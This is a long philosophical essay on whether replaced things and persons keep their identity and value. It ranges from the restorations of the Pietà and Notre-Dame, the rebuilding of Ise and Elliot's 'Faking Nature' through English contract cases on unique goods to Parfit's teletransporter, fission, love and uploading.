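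Integral restoration fills the gaps in a work with new material. Purist restoration, the alternative, only cleans the work and reattaches original fragments. The Vatican's team used an old plaster cast to shape the missing parts of the *Pietà*. *Fifteen Blows with a Sledgehammer*, on stpetersbasilica.info, reports that the left eye took at least twenty attempts, and that the restorers used a reversible adhesive in case someone later invented a better paste.

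In 1978 the American philosopher Mark Sagoff objected to restoring Michelangelo's *Pietà* with moulded pieces. He held that people value a work of art as the product of a particular process, so a nose that Michelangelo did not carve is no part of his sculpture, however well it fits. In *Art and Identity* (2017), a reply to a critic, Sagoff explained that he thought the *Pietà* was still the same statue after the attack, but irreparably damaged. Visitors to the restored statue attend to Michelangelo's carving and somebody else's additions at once, and cannot see which is which.

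A restorer can reply that Michelangelo was responsible for the statue's shape, including the Madonna's nose, as well as for the surface of the marble. A visitor who sees her without a nose is looking partly at damage done by Toth, which is also foreign to Michelangelo's work. The surviving marble is also as authentic with a resin nose attached as without one.

Sagoff's rule also has awkward consequences in extreme cases. Suppose one *Pietà* has been vandalised so often that only a cleaned and carefully reassembled stump remains, while another is intact except for one replacement fingertip. If any foreign part ruins the work, the stump is the better Michelangelo. Carried further, the rule seems to favour even a heap of authentic rubble. Sagoff can exclude the rubble because, like Wiggins, he requires continuity under a kind, and rubble is not a statue, but this requirement does not resolve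 the case of the fingertip.

Sagoff's complaint about hidden additions is more persuasive, but a restorer can address it by making the new parts recognisable and publishing a record of them. He thought the repair would have been worse if the Vatican had kept it secret.

Hales (2023), in *Value Pluralism in Restoration Aesthetics*, argues that no restorer can satisfy everyone, because restored things have three sorts of value and no restoration can maximize them all. Relic value includes age and originality, aesthetic value concerns how a thing looks or sounds, and practical value concerns whether people can still use it. Saito (1985), in *Why Restore Works of Art?*, adds that cultural and historical considerations can matter as much as aesthetic ones. That seems right for the *Pietà*, which stands in a church where people pray.

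*Reflections on the Ethics and Aesthetics of Restoration and Conservation* points out that we have few qualms about repairing a human body with whatever material restores its function. Buildings are often more like bodies than like statues in this respect, because people need to use them. A congregation, for example, needs its cathedral to have a roof.

### Ise and Notre-Dame

At Ise in Japan, carpenters rebuild the main Shinto shrines every twenty years. The custom dates from 690, and the sixty-second rebuilding finished in 2013. Each shrine has two neighbouring plots, and the carpenters put up the new building on the empty one. Priests move the sacred objects into it, and workers then dismantle the old building and send much of its timber to other shrines. For a short time the old and new buildings stand side by side, so they cannot be one building. In the terms used earlier, Ise preserves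 a type by making new tokens of it.

Notre-Dame in Paris is a case of repair. The fire of April 2019 destroyed its medieval roof frame and spire and brought down parts of the stone vault, but the walls and towers survived. The French government first announced a competition for a new spire, but in 2020 President Emmanuel Macron agreed to rebuild the old one instead. Architects could work from detailed surveys made before the fire. The cathedral reopened in December 2024.

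| | Ise | Notre-Dame |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Carpenters repeat the previous building's design | Architects reproduced the roof and spire as they were before the fire |
| Material | New cypress each time | Most of the old stone, with new oak, lead and stone where the fire destroyed the old |
| Craft | Each generation teaches the next by building | Carpenters hewed much of the new roof frame with axes |
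| Site | Two neighbouring plots, used in turn | The same foundations |

Neither the rebuilding of Ise nor the restoration of Notre-Dame keeps everything it aims to keep. Wars interrupted the rebuilding of Ise for more than a century, and historians think details of the design have changed over time. At Notre-Dame, the restorers had to choose which earlier state to bring back. The spire that burned was a nineteenth-century design by Eugène Viollet-le-Duc, taller than the one it replaced, so anyone who wanted the thirteenth-century cathedral had reason not to rebuild it.

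The two practices also have different purposes. The priests of Ise want a fresh dwelling for a deity rather than a conserved old building, so old timber would defeat the purpose. The builders in Paris wanted people to walk into the cathedral they remembered, which was easier because most of it was still standing.

### Two definitions of authenticity

In 1964 an international congress of architects and conservators adopted the Venice Charter, which is still the best-known set of rules for restoring monuments. Its preamble refers to handing monuments on "in the full richness of their authenticity" but does not define authenticity. The rules imply that it depends on original material and reliable evidence. Restorers must respect the original fabric and stop "at the point where conjecture begins". New parts must suit the whole but remain "distinguishable from the original", which partly answers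 Sagoff's complaint. On archaeological sites, restorers may reassemble original pieces but not reconstruct missing ones.

The charter also requires restorers to respect sound work from every period of a monument's life. This supports the case for Viollet-le-Duc's spire, though a copy made of new wood is not nineteenth-century work. Ise fits the charter much less well, because a shrine finished in 2013 has hardly any authenticity if authenticity depends on old material.

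Experts from 28 countries met in Nara, Japan, in 1994 to discuss this kind of difficulty. The repair of ancient wooden temples was a more pressing issue than Ise, which people often cite to explain the meeting. At Hōryū-ji, which has some of the oldest wooden buildings in the world, carpenters periodically take structures apart, replace the rotten pieces and put the rest back. Under the resulting Nara Document, people judging authenticity may consider form and design, materials and substance, use and function, traditions and techniques, location and setting, and "spirit and feeling". They must judge each place within its own culture and not by fixed criteria.

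Under the Nara Document, Ise can be authentic in design, technique and use even though its timber is new. But a developer with a plausible replica can probably also defend it as authentic by citing one of the aspects the document lists. The document works best if people say in which respect a place is authentic, just as a claim that two states are the same should list the variables compared.

### Can a landscape be a forgery?

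Mining companies often promise to restore the landscapes they mine. In *Faking Nature*, Elliot (1982) considers a company that wants to mine coastal dunes for rutile, a titanium ore, and promises to rebuild them afterwards. He uses "the restoration thesis" for the company's claim that the rebuilt dunes would fully make up for the loss. To test this claim, he supposes that the company rebuilds the dunes so well that nobody could tell, even on close inspection, that they had been mined.

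Elliot argues that the value of dunes and forests depends partly on their origins, not only on their species, tall trees and striking rocks. If origins didn't matter, the restoration thesis would be true. He supports this with examples of artworks. If the council wanted to lay a sewer under a sculpture in his garden that was too fragile to move, he would not accept an indistinguishable replica from the engineer as full compensation. He would not be content if a Vermeer he received for his birthday turned out to be an exact copy of a lost one. In a third example, he treasures a delicate carving until he learns that someone was killed to provide the bone. In each case, facts about an object's past change what it is worth to him, though the object looks the same.

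Elliot then imagines John, a lover of wilderness, in three situations. In the first, John is wired to a machine that gives him the experience of a wilderness hike. In the second, he walks among plastic trees that he takes for real ones. In the third, he visits a living forest that people have replanted on an old strip mine. Each is better than the one before, but Elliot thinks that John doesn't get what he wants in any of them, which is a forest that grew without human help. Elliot himself had long admired a stand of tall, straight, evenly spaced mountain ash, but he thought less of it once he discovered that people had planted it after a fire.

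Elliot qualifies his position by accepting that diseases are natural and bad, that it can be good to turn barren land into something richer, and that other considerations can outweigh naturalness. He also argues that a boundary around a national park does not make the park artificial, because what grows inside keeps its causal connection with the past.

*"Faking Nature": A Review* argues that the comparison with forgery is unfair because forgers deceive people and restorers usually do not. It suggests that repairing the Sistine Chapel ceiling would be a better analogy. This is a fair criticism of the word "faking", but it does not apply to the garden sculpture, where the council's engineer openly offers a replica and his offer still falls short. The review makes a stronger point when it says that natural areas are not more valuable just because some people value them more. Elliot's examples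 show that he and many others care about origins, but anyone who doesn't share that reaction can ask for a further reason.

In *Restoration of Art and Restoration of Nature*, Light separates malicious restorations, which are promised to justify doing damage, from benevolent ones, which repair damage already done. He thinks benevolent restoration is more like mending a painting than forging one. Volunteers who pull out invasive plants so that native ones can return resemble a purist restorer removing someone else's additions. Light also imagines a three-panel painting whose middle panel is damaged in a road accident. Mending that panel makes the painting whole again, and a replanted strip of forest might likewise connect two old wildernesses.

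But Light agrees with Sagoff that a restorer who adds new parts produces a combined work, and he accepts that a replanted area therefore lacks the full value of original nature, however good the planters' motives. He disagrees with Elliot mainly about how much this matters. It matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to allow a mine, because the original dunes can still be protected, but someone deciding whether to replant a mine that closed decades ago can only choose between restoring the forest and leaving the mine as it is.

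The analogy with art also weakens over time. A copy of a Vermeer will never have been painted by Vermeer, but a replanted forest keeps seeding itself, and after several centuries most of what is there will have grown without human help. Elliot partly accepts this when he says that John has less to complain about if a forest has regenerated by itself, though he thinks the break in its history still matters.

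### Juukan Gorge

In May 2020 the mining company Rio Tinto blasted two rock shelters at Juukan Gorge in Western Australia to reach about eight million tonnes of high-grade iron ore. People had sheltered there more than 46,000 years ago. Archaeologists had found a 4,000-year-old piece of plaited hair at the site, and DNA tests linked it to living members of the Puutu Kunti Kurrama and Pinikura people, the traditional owners.

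Rio Tinto had the state government's consent and an agreement to pay the traditional owners for mining on their land, and it had funded excavations that rescued some 7,000 artefacts. Few people thought this settled the matter. John Ashburton, who chaired the traditional owners' land committee, said the owners were grieving for a lost connection to their ancestors. The company's chief executive and two other senior managers lost their jobs. A parliamentary committee's interim report, *Never Again*, recommended restitution and a reconstruction of the shelters at the company's expense.

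In 2022 the company and the traditional owners agreed on a remedy that included a confidential sum for a new foundation. The traditional owners had good reason to accept the money, which can support education or help protect other sites. But it could not replace the shelters, because the owners valued a connection with particular ancestors through the place where those ancestors had lived. A reconstruction could not replace the shelters either, because even if it had the right shape and location, it would not have the floor where people slept 46,000 years ago.

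### When a court will insist on the thing itself

In English law, the normal remedy for a broken contract is damages. A court will consider specific performance, an order to carry out the contract itself, only if damages would be inadequate. If a merchant fails to deliver 100 tonnes of wheat at £200 a tonne and the market price has risen to £230, the buyer gets £3,000 and buys wheat of the same kind elsewhere. Wheat is fungible, so this normally leaves him where the contract would have put him.

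Courts had long applied a similar test to people who withheld someone else's property. In *Fells v Read* (1796), a club of former parish overseers in Westminster sued in the High Court of Chancery to recover its tobacco box. The box had cost fourpence, but successive overseers had added engraved silver to it for decades. The court held that it could order an object's return without putting a price on it if damages could not compensate for its loss.

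The leading case on buyers is the High Court of Chancery's *Falcke v Gray* (1859). Mr Falcke, who had dealt in china and curiosities for twenty-five years, rented Mrs Gray's furnished house for six months, with an option to buy two china jars for £40. Her agent had suggested that price, though he admitted he did not know what the jars were worth. Mrs Gray began to have doubts and showed the jars to another dealer, Mr Watson, who immediately offered her £200 and took them away.

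Falcke sued for the jars. His lawyers argued that there might not be another such pair in England, whereas anyone could buy a horse in the market. They also argued that nobody could calculate fair damages, because the jars' value depended on what one or two enthusiasts might imagine them to be worth. The court accepted that a buyer of "articles of unusual beauty rarity and distinction" could have the articles themselves, according to the summary in *Falcke v Gray*. But Falcke still lost, because he had known that the price was far too low and Mrs Gray had not. Specific performance is a discretionary remedy, and the court would not use it to enforce such an unequal bargain.

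Parliament later put the power into general terms in section 52 of the *Sale of Goods Act 1893*, which let a court, "if it thinks fit", order a seller to deliver specific or ascertained goods (those the parties have identified) rather than keep them and pay damages. The Act of 1979 repeats the section almost word for word. The section does not mention uniqueness, but judges still ask whether damages would be adequate. *Sale of Chattels and Specific Performance* says the order is available more or less as a matter of course for an Old Master or an irreplaceable heirloom, and argues that officers can seize the object and hand it over if necessary.

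Courts do not order a seller to hand over goods just because they are old or elegant. In *Cohen v Roche* (1927), a furniture dealer wanted a set of Hepplewhite chairs to sell in his shop. The judge found the chairs unremarkable and awarded damages instead. The buyer's purpose probably counted against him too, since a dealer buying stock mainly wants the profit.

A dealer can obtain an order for delivery if the object is special enough. In the High Court case *Gregor Fisken Ltd v Carl* (2020), a dealer's company had bought a Ferrari 250 GTO for $44 million without its original gearbox, which the seller had promised to hand over if he recovered it. When the gearbox turned up at a workshop in California, the seller demanded another $500,000. Both sides agreed that the company could claim no more than nominal damages, but the judge still ordered delivery. He thought that reuniting the car with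 its original gearbox would add to the car's importance, and he saw no good reason to let the seller keep something he had promised and could easily give up.

Sometimes the parties disagree about whether the thing on offer is the unique thing. In the High Court case *Hubbard v Middlebridge Scimitar Ltd* (1990), a company agreed to pay £10 million for "Old Number One", the Bentley that won at Le Mans in 1929 and 1930, then withdrew because it doubted the car's authenticity. Mechanics had replaced the chassis, body and engine over the years. The seller's own expert could identify only the pedal shaft, gearbox casing and steering column as parts of the 1930 winner. He agreed that the car failed a test of physical originality "dismally", but said it completely passed a test of historical continuity.

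The judge ruled for the seller, deciding that the car was the "authentic" Old Number One, though not "original" or "genuine" as enthusiasts use those words. New parts had been added gradually enough for the car to keep its identity, and no other Bentley could be called Old Number One, although the car's old engine had gone into another famous car. This reasoning resembles Nozick's closest-continuer theory of identity.

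Courts can make these orders only while the thing exists. If Mrs Gray had broken the jars instead of selling them to Watson, Falcke could have asked only for money, however rare they were.

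## Persons: survival, duplication and replacement

When a careless driver kills someone, an English court can order him to compensate the family, much as it could have made Mrs Gray pay for broken jars. The money does not undo the death, but it is harder to say what would. Suppose a machine could build a living woman exactly like the one who died, with all her memories. Before she died, the original woman would have wanted to know whether she had any reason to look forward to that new life. Her husband, who wants her back and not a lookalike, would ask whether the new woman is his wife. A stranger trying to be impartial might ask only whether the world has regained what it lost. The three could reach different answers while agreeing about what the machine did.

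People who believe in resurrection met a version of this problem long ago. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) mentions Christians who insist on burial because they think that even God could make only a replica of someone whose ashes have scattered. Other Christians think that God could collect the matter that made up the body when it was last alive and reassemble it, as a watchmaker reassembles a watch. But a body replaces most of its matter over a lifetime, so God could presumably also reassemble the body that an old man had at the age of ten. The boy and the old man would then both consist of matter from the man's own body, but they could not both be him.

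### The teletransporter

The British philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a machine that takes travellers to Mars. A scanner on Earth records the exact state of every cell in the traveller's brain and body while destroying them. The record takes three minutes to reach Mars by radio, where another machine builds an exactly similar body out of new matter. The man who wakes up there seems to remember pressing the button that started the scan, and he has a cut on his lip matching the one the traveller got shaving that morning. Some people regard this as the fastest way to travel. Others think the traveller dies and the man on Mars, whom Parfit calls his Replica, is somebody else.

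Later in the story, an improved scanner leaves the traveller's body intact but damages his heart, so he will die within days. He talks to his Replica over an intercom, and the Replica promises to look after his wife and children and to finish the book he is writing. There are clearly two people, since the man on Mars feels nothing when the man on Earth pinches himself. The man on Earth will probably conclude that he is about to die and that having a Replica is a small consolation.

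Parfit thought this conclusion much too gloomy. In his view, what matters in survival is a psychological relation, Relation R. It includes direct connections, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier intention, and the overlapping chains they form over time. The Replica stands in this relation to the traveller, so he concluded that being destroyed and replicated is about as good as ordinary survival.

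Parfit admitted that this is hard to believe when the original is still alive. In *What Does Matter*, a later chapter of the book, he compares the man on Earth to someone who has taken a sleeping pill that leaves him awake for an hour, but who will remember nothing of the second half-hour the next day. If he solves a problem during that half-hour, he has to leave himself a letter. Nobody thinks the half-hour ends in death, although no later person will remember it. The comparison helps, but the man who took the pill wakes up with the same brain, which is what people who distrust the machine want to keep.

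Parfit also doubted that "will it be me?" always has an answer. He imagined a series of operations in which surgeons replace different percentages of his cells with exact duplicates. If they replace none, the patient who wakes up is Parfit, and if they replace all of them, the result is the same as using the teletransporter. If the question always had a yes-or-no answer, then somewhere in the series a few extra cells would determine whether he or someone else woke up. No experiment could find that point, because every patient would be equally sure that he was Parfit. *The Unimportance of Identity* (1995) compares the middle cases to asking whether Parfit still has the same audio system after replacing half its components. Someone who knows which parts he replaced knows everything there is to know, apart from how to use the word "same".

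The English philosopher Bernard Williams held that a person's continued existence is all or nothing, according to the lecture notes in Pomona College's *Problems of Philosophy* (2023). He argued that it is hard to see how anyone could be half afraid of a pain because it is indeterminate whether the pain will be theirs. Parfit's explanation is that we half believe in souls, even if we deny it when asked.

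### The fission argument

Parfit's main argument does not depend on the teletransporter. Parfit, in *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters*, another chapter of the book, imagines a patient with a fatally injured body who is one of three identical triplets. Both of his brothers have suffered fatal brain injuries. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The patient would survive if surgeons moved his whole brain into a brother's body.
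2. People have survived strokes and injuries that disabled half the brain.
3. So the patient would survive if surgeons moved half his brain into one brother's body and destroyed the other half.
4. Suppose that surgeons instead move one half into each brother's body, and that both operations succeed. Two people wake up, each with the patient's character and apparent memories.
5. The patient cannot be both of them, because they are two people. Nothing makes him one and not the other. So he is neither.
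6. But his relation to each of them is, in itself, the same as his relation to the single survivor in step 3. It therefore contains everything that matters in survival.
7. So everything that matters in survival can be present without identity, and identity is not what matters.

The example assumes that either half of the patient's brain could do the work of the whole and that surgeons could divide the lower brain, which is probably impossible. Parfit did not think this mattered, because he wanted to find out what people believe about survival.

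David Lewis would reject step 5. He would say that two people shared the patient's body all along, just as there were two ships all along in the case of Theseus. But most of the dispute is about step 6. A handout from MIT OpenCourseWare (2019) bluntly states the idea behind this step, that having more "you-ish stuff around" cannot turn survival into non-survival. If this is a claim about identity, Parfit has to deny it, because on his view the second operation stops the patient from being either survivor. He needs only the weaker claim that a second success cannot take away what mattered in the first.

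Many things lose value when there are two of them, so the weaker claim needs some defence. Parfit accepts that division could make life worse in some ways. Both survivors would want to write the same book, and the woman who loved the patient could not give each of them her undivided attention. Division could also make life better, since one survivor could become a novelist and the other a philosopher. But none of these effects is anything like death, and a patient who dreaded division as much as death would be treating two survivors as if there were none. Step 6 therefore seems sound, at least as a claim about what a patient has reason to dread.

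The argument does not show that using the teletransporter would be safe. Each survivor has half of the original brain, so someone could accept the conclusion and still think that what matters is having enough of that brain. Parfit replies separately that the brain matters only because it carries a person's psychology, and that an unusual cause is no worse if the effect is the same. If artificial eyes gave a blind person exactly the experiences of normal sight, it would be odd to complain about how they worked.

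Parfit also argued more generally that if a person's identity just consists in certain physical and psychological facts, then only those facts can matter in themselves. Mark Johnston objected that such facts can instead matter because of what they make up. A heartbeat, for example, may matter only because it is part of someone's being alive. Johnston added that if physicalism is true, everything consists in facts about particles, none of which matter in themselves, so by Parfit's reasoning nothing would matter. Parfit replied that he meant a closer relation. Someone who knew all the facts about a person's body and mind, and understood the word "person", could work out the facts about identity, but no one could work out what matters about a person from facts about particles and the meanings of words. This reply answers the objection about particles but leaves the disagreement about the heartbeat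 largely unresolved.

### Bodies, animals and Guy Fawkes

Some philosophers think that a person lasts exactly as long as his body, and therefore that the teletransporter kills whoever uses it. Parfit tests this view with a patient who is partly paralysed and whose twin brother is dying of a brain disease. Surgeons could graft the patient's head onto the twin's healthy body. If a person is his whole body, the man who wakes up is the twin, who wrongly thinks he is the patient. Most people would say that the man who wakes up is the patient, with a transplanted body.

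Animalists, who hold that each of us is a human animal, have a better argument. The animal sitting in your chair has your brain, so presumably it thinks. If you are not that animal, two thinkers are sitting in your chair. Parfit answered that an animal might survive as long as its brain does, and later argued that we are the thinking parts of human animals. Olson (2015) responds to that proposal in *On Parfit's view that we are not human beings*.

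If animalists are right, the man on Mars is not the traveller, but the traveller may still have no reason to fear the machine. Labukt (2025), in *A Philosophical Metabolism Problem*, points out that not all animalists think identity is what gives people reason to care about their own future. An animalist who accepts the fission argument could say that the traveller dies but that his death matters much less than he thinks.

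Williams's objection applies to the view that psychological continuity makes the Replica the same person. In a 1957 paper, which Futility Closet's *Guy Incognito* (2011) quotes, he imagined a man named Charles who claims to remember the life of Guy Fawkes, the conspirator who tried to blow up the English Parliament in 1605. The apparent memories that historians can check all fit the evidence, and the rest are plausible. But if this could happen to Charles, it could happen to his brother Robert at the same time. They cannot both be Fawkes, and neither has the better claim. Williams concluded that Charles would not be Fawkes even if he were the only one with such memories.

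That last step relies on a rule that whether one person is the same as another depends only on the two of them. Parfit illustrates the rule's appeal with another story about the teletransporter. Suppose the traveller's record also reaches Io, one of Jupiter's moons. If the traveller is whoever is uniquely continuous with him, he wakes up on Mars and lives there until scientists on Io build a second Replica. He then ceases to exist, though his neighbours on Mars notice nothing. Critics of Nozick's closest-continuer theory made a similar objection about ships.

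But bodies can branch too. Pomona College's *Physical and psychological fission* (1999) discusses whether someone could split a body so that each half went on functioning, as happens when an amoeba divides. Parfit makes the point with his triplets, Jack, Bill and himself. Surgeons have put half of Parfit's brain into Jack's body. If a nurse drops the other half, Parfit wakes up as the man in Jack's bed, but if she delivers it safely to Bill's surgeon, he wakes up as no one. The rule therefore counts against physical theories as well as psychological ones. It is easier to keep as a rule about what matters, since on Parfit's view the patient's relation to the man in Jack's bed is just as good whatever happens to the other half.

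### Whether the same matter is worth wanting

Parfit conceded that it might not be irrational for people who would prefer to reach Mars by spaceship to care a little about keeping the same brain and body, but he thought it would be irrational to care a great deal. He compared this to someone wanting to keep the ring from her wedding rather than an exactly similar one.

A critic could answer that people often care a great deal about keeping a particular object. The widow who lost her ring down the drain might pay far more than its price to get it back, and few people would call her irrational. If she can reasonably care that much about a particular ring, it seems she can care at least as much about a particular person, including herself. In *The Irreplaceability of Persons* (2003), Grau also thinks that his defence of refusing substitutes for the people we love has consequences for the debate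 about personal identity.

The argument is weakest when it moves from rings to oneself. The widow values her ring because of its part in her marriage, and she can say what the jeweller's ring lacks. A traveller who fears the teletransporter is usually afraid that he will not wake up, rather than sentimental about his brain. If Parfit is right that there is no further fact about whether he will wake up, that fear rests on a mistake, and attachment to his old neurons is a much weaker reason to avoid the machine. The argument works better for the people who love the traveller, because the way they value him is closer to the way the widow values her ring.

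Labukt's stranger challenge starts from the claim that a person has little or no egoistic reason (the special reason each of us has to care about our own well-being) to care what happens to a replica. In support, he imagines a truthful demon who will scan you harmlessly and build a replica of you on Mars. The demon lets you choose whether he makes you very happy and the replica miserable, or the reverse. Hardly anyone would be indifferent between the two outcomes.

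Perhaps the replica matters less only because you are still around, as Nozick thought. Labukt therefore changes the story so that the scan will kill you in a week. The demon plans to torture the replica for a day in two weeks, but he will do it in two days instead if you agree to be tortured for a couple of hours now. If the replica becomes your continuer only when you die, you should accept, because the replica will then be tortured while it is still somebody else. That seems absurd, and it is a good objection to Nozick.

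Labukt then argues that there is no important difference between replication and the ordinary replacement of molecules in our bodies. If replication undermines egoistic reasons, so does replacing every molecule in the body, one at a time, within a tenth of a second. If that does, so does replacing most of them. Our bodies already replace most of their molecules, only more slowly. One study found that the human brain turns over about 0.15% of its protein per hour, which gives a half-life of around 20 days. Other molecules last longer, but Labukt thinks the half-life of the relevant ones is at most a few months. If it were three months, one sixteenth of the original molecules would be left after a year. He concludes that you should care very little, for your own sake, about what happens to you next year, and hardly at all about the next decade.

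Labukt does not claim to have proved this, only that we should take it seriously. His argument depends heavily on the step from replication to very fast replacement. He compares two cases. In the first, someone is pushed into a tank of acid while a machine builds a copy of her in her bed. In the second, her molecules are swapped one by one as she lies there. He points out that a continuous scale connects the two cases, with smaller and smaller pieces being replaced, and he cannot believe that the size of the pieces matters. But the absence of a sharp line does not show that the ends are alike. Pomona College's notes on Williams give the example of orange and red, which are different colours even though some shades in between are neither. An animalist can also point to a difference between Labukt's cases, since an animal in acid dies, while one whose molecules are swapped one by one presumably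 stays alive throughout. Someone who cares about being that animal therefore has a reason to prefer the slower method, even without believing in a soul.

Labukt's claim that speed makes no difference is harder to dismiss. He imagines two infections with no symptoms except hunger. One lasts 20 days and reduces the half-life of your molecules to 10 days, while the other lasts 4 days and reduces it to 2. Each leaves you with a quarter of your old molecules, and it would be odd to hope desperately for the slow one. Parfit similarly imagines surgeons replacing a defective brain with duplicate cells, either in a hundred operations or all at once. He also thinks the difference is trivial, but he infers that sudden replacement is as harmless as gradual replacement, whereas Labukt infers that both are bad. Parfit's inference is easier to accept, because nearly everyone is more confident of having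 a reason to save for next year than of anything about demons. Labukt suspects that this confidence is partly a bias towards the way our bodies already work.

### What the people who love someone have lost

As an earlier section mentioned, we would doubt that Ada's parents loved her if they exchanged her for Eva, a child with better qualities. Nora Kreft, in *Irreplaceability and the Desire Account of Love*, adds that Eva sleeps better at night, and that Ada is too young to know what is happening and will flourish in a new family. Nobody would get hurt, and the parents would get a child at least as good in every way, but loving parents would still refuse.

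Kreft compares this with losing a book. A new copy usually makes up for the loss completely, or partly if the old one had notes in the margins. But if Ada died and her parents then adopted Eva, we would not expect them to grieve less in proportion to how many of Ada's qualities Eva had.

She also notices that the parents would feel guilty. If they accepted the exchange in a moment of confusion and then learned that Ada was better off, they would still feel that they had wronged her by treating her as replaceable. They would feel this even if they changed their minds before anyone took her away. Parents who gave up a child purely for the child's sake might be heartbroken but need not feel guilty. Kreft uses this to criticise other theories of love. Harry Frankfurt, for example, holds that love is caring about someone for their own sake and need not involve judging them valuable. Kreft thinks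 his view explains why the parents would be miserable, but not why they would owe Ada an apology. On her own account, to love someone is to want to engage with them as a person with their own view of the world.

The guilt is evidence about what love involves, though people sometimes feel guilty when they have done nothing wrong. The case counts most strongly against the idea that someone better can replace a person we love. It is weaker evidence about a replica, because Eva is obviously a different child who has never met Ada's parents. Kreft says that a replica could not compensate a grieving lover either, and that someone who longs for one may be hoping to be deceived, but this assumes that the replica would be somebody else.

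Parfit denied that the lover would need to be deceived. He borrowed an example from Thomas Nagel, who imagined a community where everyone over thirty steps into a machine once a year that destroys their body and makes a replica that has not aged. Suppose you love a woman there named Mary Smith. Her identical twin could not take her place, because love involves a shared history. But her replica remembers that history and continues it, and Parfit thought you ought to love the replica without mourning.

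In Grau's story, the swapped friend is alive on another planet, so her duplicate is plainly a second person, whereas Nagel's community has only one Mary Smith at a time. This difference weakens the story as an apparent counterexample, even though most people would not accept the duplicate. Williams had described a world with many Mary Smiths, and he thought that anyone who loved just *a* Mary Smith would be loving a type. Wanting to be near her would be like going to a poor provincial performance of *Figaro* because there was no better one in town. Parfit agreed that such love would be disturbing, and added that it could never be mutual, because a type cannot love anyone back. So whether a husband has got his wife back may depend on how many of her exist, an uncomfortable result for him even if Parfit can accept it.

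### Persons as containers

From an impartial point of view, it can seem unimportant who is happy, as long as somebody is. Utilitarians who want to maximise total happiness therefore face the replaceability argument. Suppose a farmer painlessly kills a hen that would have had two more pleasant years, and replaces it with a chick that would not otherwise have existed and will have two equally pleasant years. Total happiness is the same as if the hen had lived. If nobody suffers from fear or grief, such a utilitarian will struggle to say what was wrong with killing the hen.

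Peter Singer discussed this argument in several editions of *Practical Ethics*, which first appeared in 1979. He was willing to apply it to animals that have no sense of themselves as existing over time, but not to persons, because persons have desires about their own future and killing them frustrates those desires. But a new person will have desires too, and will satisfy many of them. Singer considered treating each new desire as a debt that its satisfaction only cancels, so that new people could not make up for the frustrated desires of the dead. On that view, however, even the happiest life has no positive value on balance, and nobody could make the world better by having a happy child. Singer saw this problem and was never quite satisfied with his answers to it.

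The American philosopher Tom Regan thought the whole approach was mistaken because utilitarians treat individuals like cups, and care only about the sweet or bitter liquid inside them. Breaking a cup then does no harm if someone first pours the contents into another. This has strange implications for persons. If a woman would have had forty more good years, and killing her were the only way to make room for someone who would have forty-one, a utilitarian of this kind would have a reason to kill her. G. A. Cohen made a similar complaint about people who replace statues, but a statue does not lose anything from its own point of view.

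A utilitarian can reply that we reason in this way within a single life. Nobody thinks it unfair to have a dull Tuesday for the sake of a much better Wednesday. John Rawls objected that utilitarians extend this reasoning to society as a whole and so ignore that people are separate. Parfit suggested, more sympathetically, that utilitarians may not regard the boundaries between persons as very deep. If a person's existence just consists in connected experiences, the difference between two lives is less fundamental than we thought. That might make fairness between people less important, but it does little to justify killing. The woman with forty years left is not connected to her successor at all, so even on Parfit's view she loses everything that matters to her.

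In his blog essay *The Value of a Life*, McGinn goes further in the other direction, arguing that your life is worth less if you have exact duplicates, because you contribute nothing that they could not. He draws an analogy with two bird species that have evolved to be indistinguishable, and says it is less bad if one of them dies out. This is plausible for species, and it resembles Gwen Bradford's point that losing one of 650 violins is less bad than losing the last. McGinn also thinks you should value your own life less if you discover you have duplicates. This is much harder to accept, because a toothache hurts no less when a million other people have the same one, and each of those people has as much to lose as you do.

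Many people think that persons are irreplaceable regardless of how rare they are or whether anyone loves them. Kreft observes that when a stranger dies, we tend to think the world has lost something that even a replica could not restore, and we find it disturbing if someone seriously disagrees. She connects this with the Kantian idea that each person is an end in themselves. An impartial judge who accepts that idea has a reason to save the woman, and no number of happy years for other people will cancel that reason.

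### Restoring someone from a stored copy

Writers on mind uploading usually discuss scanning a brain and later running the scan as a computer program. Nobody has done this with a human being, and whether the program would be conscious is a further question. Suppose that it would be, or that a clinic could grow a living body from the scan instead. A woman has a scan on 1 March and dies in a car crash on 1 April. The clinic then restores her from the scan.

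The woman who wakes up thinks it is 1 March. Parfit would compare her to the man who took the sleeping pill, except that she has lost a month instead of half an hour. He mentions that people in Nagel's community could make a record every day in case of accidents, which would reduce the loss to a day. For him, the copy's age matters because it determines how much of her life is missing. He thinks a gap of ten days would matter little, but a gap of forty years would matter a great deal.

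But a lot can happen in a month. If she made peace with her sister on 10 March after years of not speaking, the restored woman is still angry, and the sister, who remembers the reconciliation, has to start again. If she wrote two chapters of a book, someone may find them on her desk, but she will read them as the work of a stranger who shares her opinions. A man who met her on 5 March and fell in love with her is the worst off. Her old friends may have her back, but he does not. Parfit's reason for transferring love to a replica is that the replica remembers the shared history, and this one remembers nothing of her history with him.

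What she did in March also matters. If she promised to lend a neighbour money, it is unclear whether the restored woman has to lend it, and if she robbed a bank, it seems unfair to imprison someone who does not remember planning it. Loss of memory does not normally excuse a crime, but the restored woman did not forget the robbery, because her copy was made before it happened.

Things are more difficult if the clinic makes a mistake and restores her while she is alive. The main views then give these answers:

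| View | She died, and the clinic restores a month-old copy | She is still alive when the copy wakes up |
|---|---|---|
| A person is a body or an animal | She is dead, and the copy is someone new | She is unaffected, and the copy is someone new |
| A person is her closest continuer | She is back, without her March | She is the original, and the copy is someone new |
| Identity is not what matters | Nearly as good for her as surviving with a month's amnesia | Two people carry on the life she had on 1 March |
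| The same matter is what matters | She has little or no reason to look forward to the copy's life | The same |
| Only total happiness matters | The copy makes up for her, but so would an equally happy stranger | There is an extra life, which is good if it is happy |

A stricter psychological theory, on which a person survives only if nobody else is continuous with her, gives a worse answer than any of these. When the copy wakes up, two women are continuous with the one who was scanned, so the woman eating lunch at home stops existing at that moment. This is the problem of the second Replica on Io, which is why defenders usually give some priority to the original brain.

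In *The Singularity* (2010), David Chalmers gave an argument that a person does not survive being scanned and copied. If the original is still there, the upload is clearly not the same person. Destroying the original does not change the upload, so it seems that the upload is not the same person then either. Chalmers also gave an argument that a person could survive gradual uploading. If surgeons replaced one per cent of someone's brain each month with circuits that do the same job, it is hard to believe that she would cease to exist in any particular month, and after a hundred months she would be entirely uploaded. He did not think either argument settled the matter, and regarded gradual uploading as the safer choice.

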